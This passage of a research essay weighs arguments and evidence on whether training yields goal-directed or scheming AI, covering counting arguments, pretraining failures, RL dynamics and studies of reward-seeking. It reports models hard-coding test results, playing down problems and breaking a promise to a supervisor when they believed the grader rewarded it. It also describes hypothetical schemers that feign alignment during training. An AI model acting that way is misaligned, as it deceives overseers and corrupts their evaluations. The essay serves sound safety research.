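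Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but their objection to the count doesn't justify a number that low. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but a confident prediction that it won't happen needs separate evidence. They briefly offer some, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. This is some evidence against scheming, but useful language models already react sharply to small changes, such as a "not" in an instruction.

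### Replies to the parallel

One reply is that the parody is wrong to count every table of answers equally. A commenter on the essay pointed out that more settings of a network's weights produce a given simple function than a given complex one. This simplicity bias reverses the parody's result for addition.

If all programs are 20,000 bits long and the computer ignores any bits after the working part, each unused bit doubles the number of programs that behave the same way. Memorizing 992 sums takes about 14 bits per answer, or about 14,000 in total, which leaves 6,000 bits unused and gives 2^6,000 programs that memorize. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, 19,000 are unused, and 2^19,000 programs contain the rule. A program drawn at random from those that fit the examples is then 2^13,000 times as likely to add correctly as to memorize.

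Counting programs avoids the parody's objection, but it also turns the counting argument into one about simplicity. The argument then depends on how much of the network each whole system takes up, including whatever a schemer needs to plan and pretend, rather than on there being more possible bad goals than good ones. Those who expect scheming reply that any highly capable model will have these abilities anyway, so only the goal makes a difference. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have a separate "goal slot" at all. They think a model learns habits for different contexts, and that a goal is at best a compact description people give of the resulting behaviour. Hubinger does not necessarily expect real models to divide neatly into three parts either, and if they don't, nobody knows how to compare the program lengths.

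Carlsmith replies to the parody that the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. His report had already compared training to a diner, Bob, whose tastes we do not know. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess he will eat Chinese food, though a poor one if he loves Mexican food. The reply adds that Bob went golfing last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. That tells us hardly anything about where he eats. Simplicity bias is an obvious candidate for what prevents overfitting, but schemers may have simpler goals, in which case it would favor them. A schemer also need not be overfitted in any ordinary sense, because it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

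The hazy argument works as a defence against the charge of "no evidence", but it has force only for someone who knows very little about what training favours. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about the biases of gradient descent could quickly outweigh any count.

Readers of the essay also objected that the parody relies on hindsight. They argued that engineers learned to prevent overfitting by running into it and finding methods against it, and that no one had yet done the same for scheming. The experiments with random networks only partly support this objection. Mingard and colleagues got networks that generalized badly by starting from a wider spread of weights, so ordinary design habits matter. But the typical random fits that Pakman and colleagues measured did fairly well on new images without any method against overfitting.

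There is also some evidence about goals from the video game CoinRun. Another commenter recounts that an agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, and that moving the coin in a few percent of training levels fixed this, although countless stranger goals would have fitted the new data equally well. But that agent was far too simple to scheme. More varied training can expose a misgeneralized goal because the system acts on it openly, while a capable schemer would pass every such test by giving the right answer. The example therefore weakens the counting argument for misgeneralized goals much more than the one for schemers.

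### Optimizers as a set of measure zero

Hägele and colleagues use similar reasoning to support the opposite expectation. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose next state depends on its present one by some rule. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. An optimizer of a fixed loss is a dynamical system whose steps serve to lower one particular number. They write that such systems are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems" and that we should not expect AIs to act as optimizers without considerable effort.

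Measure is the mathematical generalization of length, area and volume. A set has measure zero if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. A line has no area, for example, so a point drawn at random from a square has probability zero of lying exactly on a given line. Training can still reliably reach a set of measure zero, as the two-weight traffic program shows. The program gives exactly the right outputs in training only when a + b = 1, and the settings that satisfy this form a line in the square of possible settings. Gradient descent moves straight toward that line from every starting point, even though a random draw has probability zero of landing on it.

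Requiring exactness also makes the result look stronger than it is. If a + b only has to be within 0.1 of the target, 5% of the square qualifies. A system that lowers its loss on most steps but occasionally fails to could still be a dangerous agent, and the set of such systems need not have measure zero. The space of "all dynamical systems" generally has infinitely many dimensions and no single standard volume, so someone has to choose how to measure it. On a real computer the weights can take only finitely many values, as Carlsmith notes about his own count, so every configuration has a share above zero.

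In a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, the critical essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* answers that the systems that can produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. If rarity were a reason not to expect something, we would have to predict that language models can't write a sentence. This is the same reasoning as the overfitting parallel, so anyone who accepts that parallel against the strict counting argument has to accept this reply too.

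That leaves the milder claim that building optimizers takes considerable effort. The essay grants that this may be trivially true, but adds that AI companies are making that effort in order to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods. In the comments, a co-author of the criticized paper agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Hägele and colleagues' second reason is that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. This reason concerns how a system runs, not how many systems there are, so the objection about rarity doesn't apply to it. Their measurements of repeated runs can test it.

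Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the underlying error to creationist arguments about proteins. Creationists calculate the odds of a working protein appearing in a single random draw, sometimes as low as one in 10^150, and leave out the selection that preserves each partial success. Gyges compares this to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get from one to the other in small steps. Training similarly starts from existing models and from data that people wrote. This is a good answer to the claim Gyges addresses, that the number of possible minds makes disaster nearly certain. It is less reassuring about the training process itself, because a search that reliably follows its training signal will arrive at the wrong goal if the signal rewards that goal.

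### Coherence theorems

Another argument for expecting agents, which Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, relies on dominated strategies instead of counting. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The pizza buyer who pays to swap in a circle is following a dominated strategy. According to the argument, a system that avoids all such strategies must choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, which in the standard theory of coherent preferences is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. A very capable AI would avoid obvious losses, so on this view it would be a maximizer and would therefore pursue a goal.

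Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace gives the example of a creature that just twitches. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Even the pizza buyer is a perfect maximizer if they value swapping. The theory rules out some behaviour only if we limit what utility may depend on, for example to the pizza and money someone ends up with.

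Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, thinks the objection is technically sound but misses an important connection between this kind of consistency and goal-directedness. Grace argues that there is at least a force towards goal-directedness, because a system does best by valuing the things it cares about consistently. That force acts on systems that already care about outcomes, whereas a text predictor that doesn't steer towards any result loses nothing by being inconsistent.

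Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, examines the theorems that people usually cite, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, and finds that none of them states that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, assumes that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. One is completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

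An agent can break that condition without being open to exploitation. For example, someone may be unable to rank a job in Rome against a job in Oslo, even when the Rome job pays €100 more. Assigning each job a single value can't capture these attitudes, because Oslo would have to equal both the better-paid and the worse-paid Rome job. A trickster might try to move this person from the better-paid Rome job to Oslo, and from there to the worse-paid Rome job. The person can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes, let alone a drive to bring about the top one.

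### Turning a count into a probability

A count is evidence about training only with the same correction that Scherlis and Belrose apply to volumes. The odds that training produces one kind of system rather than another are the product of two factors. The first is the ratio between the numbers of systems of each kind. The second is how much likelier training is, on average, to end at a given system of the first kind than at a given system of the second. In Carlsmith's invented example, the first factor is 2^100 in favour of schemers. If training is on average 2^110 times as likely to end at a given non-schemer as at a given schemer, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against scheming. If it is only 2^90 times as likely, they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. The strict argument sets the second factor to 1, and so does the measure-zero argument if read as a forecast. Dividing the possibilities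 more finely changes both factors but not their product, so the paradox about chords disappears once someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

A discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives a biological example. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but mice have legs because evolution favoured them. The discussion still gives counts some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems.

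For tiny networks, researchers can estimate the second factor by comparing random draws with the results of training. Nobody has an equivalent method for goals in a large language model, but the factor clearly depends on what training rewards. Rewarding systems for completing long tasks favours those that steer towards outcomes, however rare they are among all possible systems. It favours the outcomes the developers intended only as far as those outcomes score higher than others.

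## What pretraining produces, and how its runs fail

Pretraining scores a network only on how well it predicts text. Developers have published logs of pretraining runs on trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. These logs are the best record of how often training literally fails because a run breaks down. They track loss, which reflects competence but not coherence in any of the four senses.

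### Spikes, divergence and rounding

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. If the loss never comes back down, the run has diverged. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six language models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Late in the first phase of that model's pretraining, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of about 0.41. The network would have had a loss of 12.4 if it had treated all 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely, so its predictions were briefly worse than uniform guessing.

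Most spikes are far milder. The K2 team counts a spike whenever the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median, and half of those in the big model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a biology model, compares checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after each prominent spike and finds no meaningful damage. But the chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) did not recover from their spikes unaided, and a run that nobody corrected would continue without ever converging.

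Spikes have several causes. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of data such as a single token repeated throughout. Others come from the training method. The Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by a running average of how large its slopes have been. According to *COPUS* (2026), when developers switch to larger batches and a larger step size, this average takes a while to adjust, and the steps can be too big until it does.

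Rounding can also ruin a run. The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 300 to every score should change nothing. But in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the only numbers between 256 and 512 are even integers. If two tokens have scores of 1.2 and 1.7, the second is about 1.65 times as likely as the first. If 300 is added to both, both scores round to 302 and the tokens become equally likely.

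AdamW tends to make the average score drift in this way. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained networks of 28 million to 1.4 billion weights with deliberately large step sizes. Some runs looked healthy for most of training, until the rounding error in the last layer rose sharply and the loss began to climb permanently. Lower precision made this failure happen earlier, and 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer prevented it for as long as they trained. Training that layer with SGD, which does not cause the drift, also prevented it. In separate tests on short-lived spikes, skipping the batches that triggered them only delayed the next ones. Since Chen and colleagues were trying to provoke failures, their runs show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

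### How often developers have to step in

Hardware caused much of the trouble when Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, at the end of 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run of about two months in which broken machines forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and reduced the step size. *opt 175b*, a short note on the project's logbook, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

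Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. Its developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). The same paper describes a 546-billion-weight model that recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen steps, with no batches skipped.

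Training runs reported in 2025 and 2026 varied widely in stability. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no spikes while training a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) also reports none, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "notable instability challenges", with spikes that returned even after the run was restarted from a checkpoint.

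The K2 team published the fullest counts of rollbacks and discarded branches. A rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. A discarded branch is a stretch of training that the team threw away.

| Weights | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
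| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Neither size nor data alone explains these numbers. The models with 7 and 32 billion weights trained on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller one had four times as many spikes in its final run. Reports of "zero spikes" are also hard to compare with the table, because a jump that the K2 team's formula flags could easily be too small to notice on a graph.

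Restarting from a recent checkpoint often isn't enough to get past a loss spike. In the big model's first phase, six attempts from the checkpoint at step 199,500 reached about step 199,540, and the loss exploded there in five of them. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. New spikes then appeared a little later, and the software restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run through. If bad data alone were the cause, starting further back should not have helped. The state of the network and optimizer must have mattered too, which fits the Ling developers' view that spikes come from particular combinations of data and optimizer state.

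Developers who avoided spikes mostly did so by keeping numbers inside the network from growing too large. Kimi's developers limited the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. If the largest score exceeds a fixed limit after a training step, the software shrinks the weights that produce the scores. With a limit of 100 and a largest score of 250, for example, all the scores fall to 0.4 of their former size. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized parts. Its spikes always came with extreme values in those parts. Its developers capped some of the values and, for a while after each spike, had the router use a slightly older copy of the weights. Both measures helped, though the developers say they do not fully understand why.

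The schedule for the step size probably matters as well. In *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model from the same university, the step size shrank during training, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. For five of the six newer models, the step size stayed at its maximum throughout pretraining, and spikes continued until late in the run. The step size did shrink for the sixth, and 91% of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of its run.

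### Released models are the runs that survived

Because of these repairs, a released model is a selected sample of what training yields. In the big K2 model's run, 69% of the spikes in the first phase and 35% of those in the second happened on branches that the team discarded. Spikes in repeated attempts at the same steps are counted separately, so there were fewer distinct problems than spikes. Still, the finished model's history leaves out most of the instability in phase 1.

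Developers also abandon whole runs. Hugging Face's engineers restarted the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, from the beginning after a trillion tokens because it was doing worse than expected. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) traces the problem to a subtle bug in the code that split the network across processors. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, experiments and debugging on the project used more than half as much computing time as the final run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published reports "only show what worked", so failures are probably more common than those reports suggest.

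Without this filtering, more training runs would end in useless networks, though nobody has published how many more, and the number would depend on what counts as a run. But the filter relies on loss and test scores. The monitoring software for the big K2 model tracked only the training loss, which can miss even a temporary drop in skill. In the stage after pretraining, the K2 model with 3.7 billion weights dropped by about 28 percentage points on one knowledge and reasoning test and 15 on a mathematics test, then recovered by the next checkpoint, all without a spike in the loss. An unintended goal that didn't change the model's predictions wouldn't change the loss either. Filtering therefore makes incompetent systems rarer among released models, but does little to separate predictors without goals from systems that hide their goals.

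### Many characters and no single goal

A successful run produces a network that has learned to predict text by millions of different people. It can continue a sermon, a bug report or a quarrel, each in a fitting voice. The simulator account, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, holds that the characters in the network's text can have goals but the network itself does not. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a falling stone and a flying bird without favouring either.

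The persona account looks more closely at how the network settles on a character. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting text well requires working out what kind of person wrote it, including what that person believes and wants. An ideal predictor would combine its guesses like this:

probability of next token = sum over possible writers of (probability of that writer, given the text so far × probability that this writer would continue with that token)

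Suppose there are two equally common kinds of weather columnist. Gloomy ones forecast rain 90% of the time, and cheerful ones 10% of the time. At the start of a column, the network's best prediction is a 50% chance of "rain". After three forecasts of rain, the odds that the writer is gloomy are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and the best prediction is almost 90%. If the network writes the rest of the column, it will continue as a gloomy columnist. The next column starts from 50% again, so the character is stable within a text even though the network has no general tendency to be gloomy.

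OPT's dialogue tests provide some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues had not trained the model specifically for dialogue, though its data included Reddit threads. They gave it only alternating lines labelled as two speakers. On ConvAI2, a collection of chats in which people play assigned characters, its replies overlapped with the human ones about as much as those of BlenderBot 1, which was trained on such chats (0.185 against 0.183 on a scale from 0 to 1). Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model has a strong ability to keep up a consistent persona, but overlap with human replies is only indirect evidence of consistency.

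*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that a chatbot playing twenty questions can say it has thought of an object without having chosen one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. A person who had really chosen an object would name the same one every time.

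The pretraining loss gives a reason to expect competence without a single goal. Suppose that, of the stories that reach a certain point, 70% end with the jury convicting and 30% with it acquitting. A network that predicts these outcomes with their true probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives acquittal 70% has a loss of 0.95. Any tilt towards one ending makes the predictions worse, and gradient descent works against it. The network also can't lower its loss by making that ending happen, because the rest of the story is already fixed. Pretraining thus improves the network's skill at portraying people who pursue goals, while penalizing any preference of its own that shows up in its predictions.

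A typical pretrained network is best described as a competent system with no goals of its own. It could have a hidden goal that never affects its predictions, but something in training would have to produce that goal, and learning to predict fixed text doesn't obviously do so.

A character can be dangerous even if the network has no stake in what happens. A network writing in the voice of a skilled fraudster may produce text suited to getting money out of the reader, and change its approach when the reader hesitates, for as long as the conversation lasts. In the strictest sense, coherence means pursuing one goal across different situations. The network as a whole has little of this coherence, but a character within a single conversation may have a lot. The danger therefore depends largely on which character appears and how firmly later training fixes it in place.

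### Small random changes to a finished network

Random draws essentially never produce a trained language model, but small random changes to one rarely destroy it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and added a small random number to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001. They then measured how often such a change helps:

solution density = probability that the changed network beats the original by at least m points

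For every margin m that Gan and Isola tried, this probability rose with model size. Nearby versions of the smallest models were mostly worse at reasoning tasks, whereas the large models had many better ones. The improvements were usually specialized. When Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to chemistry, they found that a change that helped on one task often hurt another. They concluded that a large pretrained network is surrounded by a "thicket" of experts.

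They turned this into a training method that uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a network, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. For models with up to 8 billion weights, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of training computation. It failed on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and on networks without pretraining. Part of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

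Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they do not require nearby experts. They left all the weights unchanged and gave each version of the model its own fixed list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which they added to the token scores at every step. This might make one version slightly more likely to write "therefore" and another slightly less likely. They then selected and voted as before.

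This raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, from 63.3% to 81.3% on the mathematics test MATH-500. Changing the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of versions to choose from, and 80.7% with five times as many. Ordinary random sampling from the unchanged model, followed by a vote, already gave 77.7%. In a larger comparison with equal numbers of versions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three.

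Voting explains much of this. If a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote among 50 attempts will almost always be right. The attempts only need to vary, and it matters little whether the variation comes from the weights or the outputs. Selection helps weaker models by removing the versions that do badly. Dufour and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights act mostly by shifting the token scores. A simple linear estimate of that shift predicted about 90% of the cases in which a change to the weights altered the model's top choice.

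They do not rule out that useful experts exist near the original weights. Their language tests stop at about 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola's density measurements go up to 32 billion and involve no voting. Even so, a high density at small margins is weak evidence of expertise, because a harmless change that flips a few borderline answers at random will raise the test score about half the time.

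Both sets of results support a more modest claim, that a large pretrained network usually stays competent when every weight moves a little. It is less clear whether its characters are equally robust. Gan and Isola suggest that there may also be thickets of personalities, but their tests measured task performance, and a network could keep all its skills while the character that uses them changes.

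## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

Pretraining leaves a network that can portray people with goals but has no obvious goal of its own. Developers then change it through RL and fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually with the same next-token loss. Either could produce the kind of coherence that worries people most, where a model pursues one goal across different situations. RL also makes a model's attempts more alike, which can look like coherence but doesn't require a goal.

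### How scores change a predictor

One round of GRPO, a widely used RL method for tasks that software can check, goes like this:

1. Give the model a problem and sample several attempts, say eight.
2. Score each attempt, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Work out each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
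4. Shift the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

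Reinforcement learning can improve a model without anyone showing it how to succeed. Suppose the model has to repair a faulty program. In some attempts it writes one fix and stops, while in others it runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. The second kind of attempt succeeds more often, so training makes it more common. Trying another route when the first is blocked distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, and here selecting attempts by their results is enough to encourage it. But the score doesn't determine whether the model is aiming for a working program, a passed test or a high score, because all three occur together as long as the tests are good.

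An update also changes the probability of attempts that the model did not make. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use this approximation for small updates:

change in log-probability of attempt i = step size × advantage of attempt j × overlap between i and j

The overlap compares the directions of the weight changes that would make each of two attempts more likely. When it is positive, reinforcing one attempt also reinforces the other. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of attempts that respond to updates in nearly the same way. In their tests on mathematics problems, attempts overlapped much more when they used the same recognizable method than when they used different ones.

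### How a slightly better strategy takes over

Suppose a model has two strategies for a certain kind of problem. Algebra succeeds 60% of the time, and trial and error succeeds 50% of the time. Let p be the probability that the model chooses algebra, and z the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If training adjusts only z, following the slope of the average score, each update is

change in z = step size × p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.5)

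With a step size of 1, algebra's share p rises from 50% to 90% after about 130 updates and to 99% after about 1,080. Two attempts at the same problem use different strategies half the time at the start, 18% of the time when p is 90%, and 2% of the time when p is 99%. By then the model has lost almost all its variety, and its success rate has risen from 55% to just under 60%.

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when one strategy is rare, because training can't reinforce what the model hardly ever tries. If algebra had started at 1%, it would have needed about 1,080 updates to become as common as the other strategy, and about 10,000 from 0.1%. A better strategy can therefore lose to one that was more common when RL began. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to study such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how they depend on the model's state before RL. Language models show signs of the same effect.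 According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), RL at first overwhelmingly samples tokens that the model has already explored, rather than the best ones.

Treating the success rates as fixed is a simplification, but it seems reasonable because *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fairly stable during RL. Training improves the model mainly by changing how often it uses each pattern, through a small number of critical tokens.

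Researchers often measure variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when only one token is possible. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that about three quarters of both the improvement and the loss of entropy came in the first twelfth of training. Performance R followed entropy H closely:

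R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. On this formula the model pays for better performance with entropy, and performance can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy runs out.

Lost variety matters most when a model gets several tries. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the original models solved more with many attempts. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose algebra always solves a certain 60% of problems and trial and error always solves a certain 50%, including 30% that both methods solve. A model that tries each method once solves 80% of the problems, while a model that only uses algebra solves 60% however often it tries.

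RL can reduce both the range of strategies a model uses and its accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five versions of RL, and with all five, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly after seeming to improve. Other strategies also became increasingly hard to elicit by prompting. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the step size and the length of attempts, three common RL methods will very probably concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy. They also prove that any given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They explain the drop by arguing that RL leaves the model with fewer strategies than it needs to maintain its accuracy.

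The simple equation also predicts the concentration. Explaining the crash requires the second theorem, because accuracy in the two-strategy example rises until the end. A model that applies one method to everything will plausibly fail on problems that need another, but the theorem relies on additional assumptions, including that different problems rarely share an answer.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the usual KL penalty of strength β, the optimal mix gives each strategy a share proportional to its starting share times e^(reward/β). If two strategies start out equally common and differ by 0.1 in reward, the odds favor the higher-reward one by 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed penalty of this kind prevents concentration if the reward gap is large enough relative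 to the penalty. Their remedy prompts the model with several methods for each problem and balances the progress of each. It beat the strongest alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points.

A model whose methods vary less is more likely to repeat its mistakes, because more of its failures come from the same method. This lowers its error-incoherence, the share of its error that changes from attempt to attempt, without giving it a goal.

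Separate runs can still settle on quite different behaviour. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 RL runs on one small chat model, with the model's own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers as the reward. All the runs used the same prompts in the same order. One version professed love for the universe, another sounded like a Party loyalist, and a third produced hyphenated word salad, yet each was largely consistent across questions. Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained models had started to say "yes" to any question. The setup is also unusual for RL, where the grader's standards don't ordinarily change along with the model. Still, it shows that a training method can produce characters that vary unpredictably between runs but are each fairly consistent.

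### Reward as a cause of habits

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to want reward, or even to know that it exists. Alex Turner argued this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward is a number that the training software uses to change the weights. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reinforce it whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing camera images at the time, so the button strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". The robot might later learn that the button changes its network, but Turner argues that it would still have no reason to seize the button, because training has reinforced only thoughts about trash and never thoughts about the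 button. Betley (2026) takes up this example in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* and proposes describing language models by patterns like these rules, meaning computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence what a model does.

The argument is a convincing objection to the idea that RL produces reward-seekers by definition, but it leaves open whether RL sometimes produces them. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train AI, so thoughts about graders can come up during RL. If those thoughts help a model score well, training will reinforce them like any others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. Examples include writing the expected test results directly into a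 program and playing down problems. A model could also learn each of these as a separate habit, so observing them isn't enough to show that they share a motive.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that seeks reward from its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave models false beliefs about what different parties prefer (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

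They created these beliefs by fine-tuning on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, because stating the grader's preference in the prompt might have made the model suspect a test. In a typical comparison, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers compact list expressions in Python code while users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

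Both parties have to appear because a model that hears only about the grader may conclude that users want the same thing. This happened in early trials. With opposed preferences, the measure is

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(r) = ln(r/(1 − r)), and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of them each version was trying to please.

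They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of coding style, later versions tended to side more with the grader. When neither party was the grader, the model's tendency to side with one over the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that RL did more than make the model more willing to follow any preference it read about.

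Another test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor something and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
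|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. Each rate comes from roughly 300 attempts. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that became honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model think about honesty, whichever behavior they said the grader favored.

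This is the most direct evidence against the view that RL produces only habits. RL had not rewarded either copy for acting on its new belief, yet the belief changed what the copy did. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would have produced the same behaviour whatever the copy believed. Højmark and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Both results are consistent with the argument in Turner's essay that reward need not become a model's goal, since RL may instead have strengthened a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. But a habit that flexible would guide behaviour in much the same way as a goal.

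It is unclear how widely this applies. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Even in o3, its strength varied between sets of tasks. The tests cover coding, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, so the results don't show that o3 has a goal it would pursue everywhere. The method can also miss reward-seeking. Some models recognized the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that.

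The definition also covers systems that value the grader's approval for its own sake and systems that seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later, like the schemers in the counting arguments. Both would side with the grader here.

### Why varied training could favour general strategies

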